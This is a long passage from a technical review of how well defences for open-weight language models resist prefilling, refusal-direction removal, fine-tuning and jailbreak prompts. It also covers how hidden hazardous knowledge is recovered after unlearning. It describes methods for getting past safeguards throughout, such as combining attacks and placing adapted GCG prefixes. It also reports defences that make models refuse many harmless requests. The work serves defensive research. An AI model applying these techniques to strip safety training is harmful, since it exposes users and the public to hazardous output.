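An attack that doesn't need the weights can be more effective than one that does. On a small Qwen model, SEAM cut compliance with plain BeaverTails requests from 30% to 1%, but prefilling, which some hosting companies let any customer do, raised it to 34%. That was higher than the 27% prefilling achieved on the undefended model, and twice what abliteration, which needs the weights, achieved on the defended one.

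Combining prefilling with abliteration can also succeed much more often than either attack alone. On the 3B Llama with SEAM, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time, abliteration 41%, and the two together 80%. TAR resisted attacks well on the small Llama and Qwen models, where none succeeded more than 30% of the time, but on Gemma3-1B abliteration succeeded against it 76% of the time.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, the version of this work presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". The Qwen result fits that description well, because SEAM's protection vanished once something other than the model supplied the opening words of the answer. The 8B Llama result is less clear, because prefilling added at most 10 points and abliteration, which did most of the damage, can suppress refusal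 at any point in an answer.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper also from ICML 2026, found similar weaknesses with somewhat different attacks. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal direction. Both substantially increased harmful answers from three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7B model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a 1B Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. Only the Llama has a defence designed specifically against fine-tuning, so the study adds one small case to those of Kuo and colleagues.

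### One attempt or ninety-six

The prefilling and abliteration columns aren't directly comparable, because prefilling had one attempt at each request and abliteration had 96. Kuo and colleagues also report what happens when the attacker tries fewer edits, chosen at random:

| Success rate of abliteration, 8B Llama | 1 edit | 5 | 10 | 20 | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
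| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 22% | 36% | 56% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 12% | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 30% | 52% | 59% | 66% | 77% |

One random edit did no better against SEAM than one generic prefill, which reached 6% on BeaverTails and 10% on HarmBench. Much of the difference between the two attacks could therefore come from the number of attempts. An attacker who tried 96 different prefills, or asked 96 times, would probably do much better than 6%, though nobody has measured this for SEAM.

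The single-edit figures also understate how effective abliteration is. The edit often does nothing useful at a randomly chosen layer, but a real attacker would try the layers on a few requests and keep the best one. The success rate of one well-chosen edit must lie between 4% and 73%. Someone who has downloaded the model can make extra attempts with little effort, though, so 73% is the relevant figure for them.

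### Conflicting figures for TAR

For TAR on HarmBench, the main results table gives 33% for abliteration and the budget test table gives 77%, although both supposedly count the best of 96 edits. The appendix mentions no difference in setup that would explain this. The 33% is hard to believe, since five random edits reached 52% in the budget test. If 77% is right, TAR's advantage over SEAM on HarmBench shrinks from 60 points to 16. The small models show similar discrepancies. For SEAM on the 1B Llama, three parts of the paper give 23%, 38% and 43%, perhaps because the researchers trained the model more than once.

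When Kuo and colleagues compared a wider set of defences, abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests, up from 26%. The wider comparison used a different judge, BeaverDam-7B, and a separate portion of the benchmark, which partly explains the difference.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
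| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its internal representations shift as they would under attack. Booster looks for weights that are hard to change through harmful fine-tuning, but it lowered the success rate of these attacks only to 71.8%.

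The new judge and requests raised the figures for every model, by 14 points for the undefended model, 25 for SEAM and 57 for TAR. If TAR's answers after abliteration are often poor, one judge might rate them useless while the other counts them as harmful. Whatever the reason, TAR's lead depends on how the researchers scored it. In this table, Vaccine resisted abliteration slightly better than TAR.

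SEAM barely helped against fine-tuning here, the attack it was designed to stop. The attacker trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues had tested a similar attack on Llama-2, with 20% harmful data, and measured harmfulness of only 9.5%. The models and measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But in the earlier test, the attacker's harmless data came from the same collection used to train SEAM. SEAM may work less well when the attacker mixes in harmless data that the defender didn't anticipate.

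### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues' remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, it computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing that direction makes harmful answers most likely. It then trains the model to find those answers less likely even after the removal. With $\tilde\theta$ for the abliterated weights and $y^-$ for a harmful answer, the loss is

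$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\text{CE}(f_{\tilde\theta}(y^-),\, y^-)\big)$$

CE is the model's error in predicting the harmful answer, so lowering this loss raises that error. A second term trains the unedited model to give refusals. On Gemma3-1B, 200 steps of this training had the following effect on BeaverTails:

| Gemma3-1B | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
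| Undefended | 6% | 20% | 93% | 96% |
| ART | 0% | 5% | 49% | 67% |
| SEAM | 7% | 16% | 80% | 76% |
| SEAM and ART | 0% | 2% | 64% | 68% |
| TAR | 5% | 4% | 76% | 66% |
| TAR and ART | 0% | 1% | 55% | 56% |

ART's training included no prefilled answers, yet it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 20% to 5%. The protection carried over from an edit of the weights to an attack through text, as the shared-weakness account of refusal would predict. Part of the drop may be due to general caution, since the ART model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

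On the 8B Llama, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but barely changed that of fine-tuning, which was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. The model that combined TAR with ART resisted fine-tuning better than any other model in the comparison, and was nearly the best against abliteration. Fine-tuning still succeeded against it 43% of the time and abliteration 67%, so an attacker who has the weights and chooses the stronger attack can succeed at least 67% of the time.

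### Hiding the refusal direction

ART is designed to keep the model safe after the edit, whereas the defence in *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) is designed to make the attacker edit the wrong thing. It targets Heretic, a free tool that measures the refusal direction and then automatically searches for the edit that removes the most refusals while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. This attack is common. By May 2026, Heretic's documentation reported that people had made more than 3,000 models with it.

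Heretic's measurement works best when the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two groups that are far apart relative to their spread, which the defence quantifies as

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{harmless}})}$$

*F* is the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the total variation within the groups. The developer adds a small set of "bait" weights to one layer and trains them to lower *F*, so that the two groups look alike where Heretic measures them. "Recovery" weights in the next layer then cancel the disturbance before it affects the model's answers. The developer repeats this across roughly the middle and later layers and merges everything into a single set of weights.

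The tests limited how far an edit could change the model's output on harmless prompts, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical output. Under the main limit of 0.10, the best edits that Heretic found left four undefended Qwen and Gemma models refusing an average of 16.25% of harmful requests, while the defended models still refused 71.75%. General ability hardly changed. Under a much looser limit of 1.0, the undefended models refused 3.75% on average and the defended models 54%. The defended model refused less in only one case, Qwen3-4B under a very tight limit of 0.05, where the best edits left it refusing 78% of requests with the defence and 97% without it.

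This approach resembles gradient masking, because the refusal direction still controls the model's behaviour and the defence only disrupts one way of measuring it. *Bait-and-Recover* used Heretic's default method throughout and leaves open whether another estimator would find the real direction. An attacker might also measure the direction on the original model, since the undefended Qwen and Gemma weights are public. A developer could prevent this by releasing only the defended version.

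The paper claims no protection against fine-tuning. It includes no comparison with TAR, RepNoise or circuit breaking, and no tests of jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak prompts that worked on the original model should usually still work, because the recovery weights are meant to make the model answer as it did before.

Newer defences against fine-tuning leave much the same uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues found that Triplet was among the strongest defences a developer can apply before release, but they did not test it against prompt attacks.

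### Knowledge that needs no retraining

Defences like TAR and SEAM treat fine-tuning as the way a model becomes harmful. This makes sense if the attacker has to teach the model something new, but often the model already has the harmful knowledge. Kuo and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning often just removes the refusal, and their results support this. Prefills and abliteration teach the model nothing, so the harmful answers must have drawn on what it already knew. A defence that makes the model hard to teach does little to stop an attacker from using that existing knowledge.

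An experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows that a model can resist fine-tuning and still reveal hazardous knowledge when prompted. Their method normally unlearns hazardous biology first, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. When they skipped the unlearning, the model scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack and an average of 35.5% after fine-tuning attacks, so an attacker would have got more from prompting the model than from retraining it. With the unlearning restored, the score before any attack fell to 28.1%, while the average after fine-tuning barely changed, at 35.2%. The simulated attacks therefore provided nearly all of the resistance to fine-tuning, and the unlearning kept the knowledge from people who could only prompt the model.

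## Does training against simulated internal attacks protect against unforeseen prompts?

It often does. TAR and ART simulate changes to the weights during training, but a developer can also simulate changes to the activations and train the model to behave safely despite them. Models trained this way resist many jailbreak prompts that were absent from their training, which is the most direct evidence that defending against white-box attacks can also protect against black-box ones. The protection tends to be strong against gibberish suffixes and weaker against prompts that rewrite or encode the whole request. Most of these models are still easy to tamper with.

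### The inner adversary and the outer step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the model at one layer. The lower part, *f*, turns a request *x* into activations, and the upper part, *g*, turns the activations into an answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

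where $y_i$ is the desired answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on it. The inner step keeps the weights θ fixed and searches for the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer step keeps that disturbance in place and adjusts the weights to make the desired answer likely again. The developer then repeats both steps, because the old disturbance may no longer work on the changed model.

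For the bomb request, δ might be a set of numbers that makes the model begin a compliant answer. The developer adds those numbers to the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. Finding δ requires gradients, so the developer uses white-box access even if the future attacker will only have a chat window. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one set-up with disturbances at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, a length limit of 6.0, and 16 gradient steps per search.

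Casper and colleagues' adversary only pushes the model away from the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted adversary, which pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer.

### Why one disturbance might stand in for many prompts

A prompt can affect the answer only through the activations it produces. Suppose a jailbreak *x′* that the developer has never seen produces activations within ε of those of the plain request *x*. Then $f(x') = f(x) + \delta$ for some δ that the adversary was allowed to choose, so

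$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

A model that refuses under the worst permitted disturbance will also refuse *x′* and any other prompt that lands in the same region, however it is worded. Robustness to every white-box attack would imply robustness to prompts for the same reason.

In practice the argument holds only approximately. The adversary takes perhaps ten or sixteen gradient steps and may not find the worst disturbance. A jailbreak also usually adds tokens, so its activations can't be matched one for one with those of the plain request. And many jailbreaks may change the activations by more than ε.

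Casper and colleagues disturb the model's internal activations rather than its input because later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a failure that is hard to find by searching through inputs may be easier to trigger there. They acknowledge that some of the disturbed activations could never come from a real input. Their threat model excludes attackers who can edit activations, since they disturb activations only to train the model.

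The idea also has some theoretical support. For a simplified transformer, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on vulnerability to prompt attacks that falls as the radius of the disturbances used in training grows.

Casper and colleagues' experiments gave mixed support. They trained an image classifier against disturbed activations and tested it on 18 kinds of attack held out from training. The trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness improved 68% more than with adversarial training on the pixels. Pixel training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. On a text classifier tested with handwritten adversarial examples, the advantage was only about 1%. They also trained Llama-2-7B-chat but did not test it against jailbreaks. Some versions of the training strengthened backdoors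 the researchers had planted, which were keywords that triggered a fixed response.

### Jailbreaks held out from training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) directly tested the idea on jailbreaks in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. In their continuous adversarial training (CAT), the adversary perturbs only the prompt's embeddings. A variant called CAPO trains on preferences between safe and harmful answers and needs no harmless conversations. The training data contain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so the models were not trained on any of the three attacks in the table. AutoDAN, the only one not described earlier, evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

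| Success on 40 HarmBench requests, before → after training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |

The gain against GCG came from the internal adversary. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training without it, the training changed GCG's success by only one request on each model, a fall of 2.5 points on Gemma and a rise of 2.5 on Phi-3. Computing an embedding disturbance also takes only 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one of the GCG updates in R2D2's training.

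Protection against PAIR was less consistent. CAT did nothing against it on Phi-3 and very little on Mistral, although CAPO stopped it completely on Phi-3. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but their *p*-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding disturbances with disturbances at four deeper layers. They too used no jailbreak prompts in training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct they compared the result with ordinary refusal training:

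| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original model | Refusal training | With internal adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but it made PAIR more successful. Only adding the internal adversaries reversed that increase. They also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points, and the researchers could still jailbreak it by hand, for example by presenting a request as a history question for school. This comparison can't show how much the deeper layers contributed and how much the embeddings did.

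### Training with the refusal direction removed

The refusal direction gives developers a known harmful disturbance, so they don't have to search for one. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first checked that jailbreaks act on this direction. Arditi and colleagues had shown this for one suffix on one very small model. Yu and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten jailbreaks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

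Researchers measured how successful attack prompts shifted the model's activations. For all four attacks, the average shift pointed away from refusal far more than chance would predict. They then reran the prompts while holding the activation along the refusal direction at its usual value for the plain requests, and most of the attacks stopped working. This second result is much better evidence that prompts and abliteration exploit a common weakness.

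Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from a random share of the harmful training examples and trains the model to refuse regardless. It recomputes the direction every four steps because training moves it. Yu and colleagues argue that the removal is close to the worst disturbance possible, because it did more damage than nearly all of 99 random disturbances of the same size. This is weak evidence, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have much effect. An optimised disturbance would have been a better comparison.

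The results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct put prompts and an edit to the activations side by side:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten jailbreaks | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues' model) | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
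| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |

None of the prompt attacks were used to train CAT, LAT or ReFAT. ReFAT's training included removal of the refusal direction, so its 10.4% under that attack is unsurprising. Although LAT's training disturbed the activations, it protected the model less well against this unseen edit to them (45.0%) than against unseen prompts.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in a method called DeepRefusal. During training, they removed the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions and started some answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. The model therefore trained against abliteration and prefilling. They held out GCG, handwritten jailbreaks and CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task, for testing. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG's success rate fell from 24% to 2% and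 CodeAttack's from 87.1% to 0.2%.

Xie and colleagues also varied the probability of removing the direction while keeping the rest of the training the same:

| Probability of removal in training | GCG | CodeAttack | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
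| 0.5 | 2% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

I expect a sceptic would find this the clearest evidence that the protection carries over to unseen prompts, because only the probability of simulating the internal attack during training changes between rows, and two unseen prompt attacks succeed less often as it rises. At a probability of 0.3, CodeAttack had almost stopped working, although removing the direction itself still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

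GCG succeeded 50% of the time when training used either prefilled openings or removal of the refusal direction alone, and 2% of the time when it used both. With removal alone, prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. Shallow alignment and reliance on the refusal direction therefore look like partly separate weaknesses, and GCG can apparently exploit either.

DeepRefusal did less well in other tests. On Mistral-7B, CodeAttack succeeded against it 73.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% against circuit breaking. On Llama-2-7B, it resisted removal of the original model's refusal direction, which had been used in training, but removing a direction measured on the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The pattern was reversed for circuit breaking on Llama-3, where removing the newly measured direction succeeded 1.2% of the time and removing the original model's direction succeeded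 48.0% of the time, so evaluators need to test both.

### Prompts with a different meaning

PAIR rewrites the whole request, so the resulting activations could easily lie outside the region that a small disturbance can reach. The retests in *MixAT* fit this explanation. On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% but PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. For 92.5% of requests, at least one of the seven tests, which included the plain request, still succeeded.

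MixAT covers a different region by placing some of its disturbances around PAP's persuasive rewritings, the only jailbreaks in its standard training.

| At least one attack succeeds | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 90% | 100% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| LAT, retrained with public code | 67.5% | 75% |
| MixAT | 25% | 15% |

The model that Sheshadri and colleagues released did better than the retrained LAT version of Llama-3, at 40%, so LAT's results depend a good deal on training details. MixAT's results also depend on how it combines rewriting and disturbance. A variant trained on the same kinds of each, but separately rather than one on top of the other, reached 37.5% on Llama-3, compared with 25% for MixAT.

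A larger ε would cover more prompts, but also more activations that belong to harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε and found a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. In their main text, they associate a larger ε with more robustness and less usefulness, but in their appendix they describe the opposite trend, so it is hard to recommend a value of ε from their results.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that the main problem is a lack of variety in the simulated attacks. Earlier methods apply one disturbance at a time, usually towards one kind of compliant answer. The paper tests four of them (targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and the newer DAT) on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The methods cut the score for GCG from 49.9 to between 4.0 and 6.9, and for translated requests from 15.8 to about 6. But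 for CodeChameleon, which encodes the request and wraps it in code, the score only fell from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2.

Their own method learns many disturbances $v_1, \dots, v_K$ at an early layer together. For each one, it measures the average change $c_k$ that the disturbance causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. It collects these changes as the columns of a matrix *C* and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This satisfies

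$$\lVert C \rVert_* \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert c_k \rVert_2$$

with equality only when the changes are all at right angles to one another. The adversary therefore gains from disturbances that have large effects and from disturbances that have different effects. Some of the learned disturbances led to role-play, others to code or to answers in another language, although the developers had specified none of these.

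Training against simulated internal attacks lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6.3, with all seven jailbreak methods held out of training. The 64 most dissimilar disturbances protected the model as well as the full set of 512. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even these disturbances cover only activations close to the original ones.

### The cost in refusals

Some of the protection comes from general caution. *MixAT* reports that undefended Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the LAT version answered 78.8%, the CAT version 52.4% and the MixAT version 40.4%. The MixAT version, which had the best protection, therefore refused well over half of these harmless requests. Before CAT training, Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of a set of ordinary requests, such as explaining how to bake a cake. After training, it answered 65%.

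In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 refused 10.0% of borderline harmless requests before any of this training. The four earlier methods raised that to between 27.4% and 38.4%, and the new method raised it to 19.5%. Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT barely changed the same model's compliance on XSTest, but they had included 150 other XSTest examples in its training. This may explain why ReFAT did worse on Chen and colleagues' different set of requests.

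### What happens when the attacker has the weights

The min-max objective limits the adversary to disturbances of size ε, but someone running their own copy of the model can ignore that limit. The models Xhonneux and colleagues trained resisted embedding attacks within the limit better than the original models did. When they removed the limit, the attack broke every model they had trained.

Xie and colleagues' tests of LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct show the sharpest contrast between attacks. GCG succeeded 2% of the time and prefilling never did, but removing the refusal direction succeeded 91.0% of the time, almost as often as on the undefended model (92.5%). ReFAT and DeepRefusal resist this last attack much better because their training simulates it.

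Fine-tuning attacks are even further from what latent adversarial training (LAT) covers, because LAT perturbs the model's activations, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Sheshadri and colleagues tested methods for unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with and without LAT, retraining each model up to 20 times on the same two passages of the forgotten material. With gradient ascent alone, which unlearns by raising the model's error on hazardous text, retraining raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 37.4% to 63.0%, about the same as the original model's 62.5%. With LAT added, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 55.4%.

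Averaged over the methods and subjects, this brief retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it, about a fifth less. Against PAIR and GCG, LAT had reduced attack success by about three quarters compared with refusal training alone. The two results concern different tasks and can't be compared exactly, but LAT helped much less against retraining than against PAIR and GCG. Che and colleagues found no such gain against tampering, which restored a higher biology score to RMU with LAT than to RMU alone.

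Xie and colleagues place fine-tuning outside the scope of DeepRefusal, and Yu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include it. It is still unclear whether training against removal of the refusal direction also slows down an attacker who retrains the model, but it is discouraging that ART did not slow such an attacker on the 8B Llama.

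## Can either attacker recover unlearned knowledge?

Either attacker can usually recover at least some unlearned knowledge. An attacker with the weights can restore most of what the popular unlearning methods suppress, often by training the model on text that contains none of the missing knowledge. An attacker limited to prompts recovers less, though more than early tests suggested. Both kinds of attack work because these methods mostly hide knowledge and leave it in the weights. Some newer methods resist these attacks better, but few have been shown to resist both attackers.

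### Hidden and removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. With *Y* for the correct answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) for the weights after it, the condition is

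$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model merely hides the date, its weights still depend on the answer, even if the model never gives it.

| | Hidden knowledge | Removed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with prompts only | Sees wrong answers or gibberish, unless a prompt gets around the block | Sees wrong answers or gibberish |
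| Attacker with the weights | Gets the answers back with a small edit or brief training on other material | Has to teach the model the facts again |

The top row shows why ordinary testing can mislead a developer. According to *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, methods that change the weights generally rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions adequately indicate what knowledge remains in the model.

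### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the best-studied example. It scrambles the model's activations at one early layer whenever the text is hazardous, and leaves them alone otherwise. Write $M_\theta(t)$ for the activations at that layer on token *t* of the model in training, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for those of a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

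where $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text *x*. The vector *u* is random, but the developer chooses it once and keeps it fixed, and *c* sets its size. The first term therefore pulls the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second is the retain term, which keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets its weight.

RMU trains only layers 5, 6 and 7, so it cannot erase anything stored in the layers above them. In the original Zephyr-7B, which many of these studies use, the correct answer to a hazardous question first becomes readable at about layer 19. After RMU, the weights that turn layer 7's output into that answer are unchanged, but their input is now noise.

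Li and colleagues, who developed the WMDP benchmark, initially interpreted their results more optimistically. They tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that pushes activations along directions computed from keywords. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG extracted answers from the original 34-billion-parameter model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

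Neither probing nor GCG can establish that knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe reads activations and can miss information that is present only in the weights. If noise enters at layer 7, the later activations may not contain the answer, even if the weights could still produce it from a clean input. GCG may also fail because noise disrupts its search, much as gradient masking disrupted attacks on image classifiers.

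### Attacks adapted to unlearning

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning differs from refusal training once the attacker has the weights. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, one trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO) to make hazardous answers less likely, and one trained only to refuse questions on the same subjects, using a standard method, DPO. To detect knowledge behind a refusal, they ignored the text the model wrote and took as its answer whichever of the four multiple-choice options it gave the highest probability.

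The attack used a version of GCG adapted to RMU. RMU's noise persists once hazardous content has triggered it, so the optimised string was placed before the question, where it could prevent the noise from being triggered. The loss gave more weight to early tokens, and the string was optimised on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

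| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adapted GCG prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

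RMU resisted the attempt to read answers from its layers, consistent with Li and colleagues' probes, but every other attack succeeded. In one, the researchers found the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original's at every layer. Removing those directions restored all the lost accuracy without changing any weights. Pruning succeeded by deleting only 0.9% of RMU's weights.

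Fine-tuning on harmless text is even more telling. Ten examples of general biology, chosen to exclude the hazardous material, raised RMU to 61.6%, refusal training to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%. These examples can't have taught the models the answers, and neither can the single training step in Che and colleagues' study.

NPO was the hardest to reverse in most of these tests. However, it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

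The adapted GCG prefix is the important row for an attacker without the weights. Like other GCG strings, it can be used without gradients, although finding it requires them, and this one works across questions. It restored 24 of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed. In the comparison of eight unlearning methods, the best prompt raised a different RMU model's score only from 26% to 34%. Part of the gap between prompts and tampering in that comparison probably exists because the prompts weren't adapted to RMU.

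However, 53.9% overstates what a chat user would get. Łucki and colleagues found that the highest-scoring prefixes did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation, and that prefixes that did often produced confident wrong answers. People can also succeed without gradients. Deeb and Roger cite a 2024 study in which handwritten jailbreaks worked on an RMU model that had withstood many automated attacks.

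### Retraining on independent facts

If a model answers correctly after an attacker fine-tunes it on hazardous text, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from that text. Counting the training steps doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need, and some defences slow training down.

Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem by separating the facts used for the attack from those used for the test. They take facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then split the facts into a set *T*, which the attacker may train on, and a set *V*, which the attacker never sees. If retraining on *T* also brings back *V*, the answers to *V* must have been in the weights, and retraining evidently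 removed a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact.

In each run, the attacker trained on 628 facts and the researchers tested 157 others. The facts came from four collections: historical dates, school and university subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays. Unlearning used plain prose while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed merely by suppressing one format. The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers. The result is a recovery rate:

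$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Even when the researchers made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the material it should keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the hidden knowledge.

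The results differed for the birthdays, which the researchers had made up and so had to teach the model by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on *V* after training on *T*, which confirms that the facts were nearly independent. After unlearning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would produce. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as one would expect from the wrapper account. If so, testing an unlearning method on invented facts taught by fine-tuning could make the method look better than it is.

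The design is also sensitive to its data. In an earlier version of the study, some invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the birthdays after all three methods. A reviewer's question exposed the duplicates, and once they were corrected, retraining recovered the birthdays after only one of the methods.

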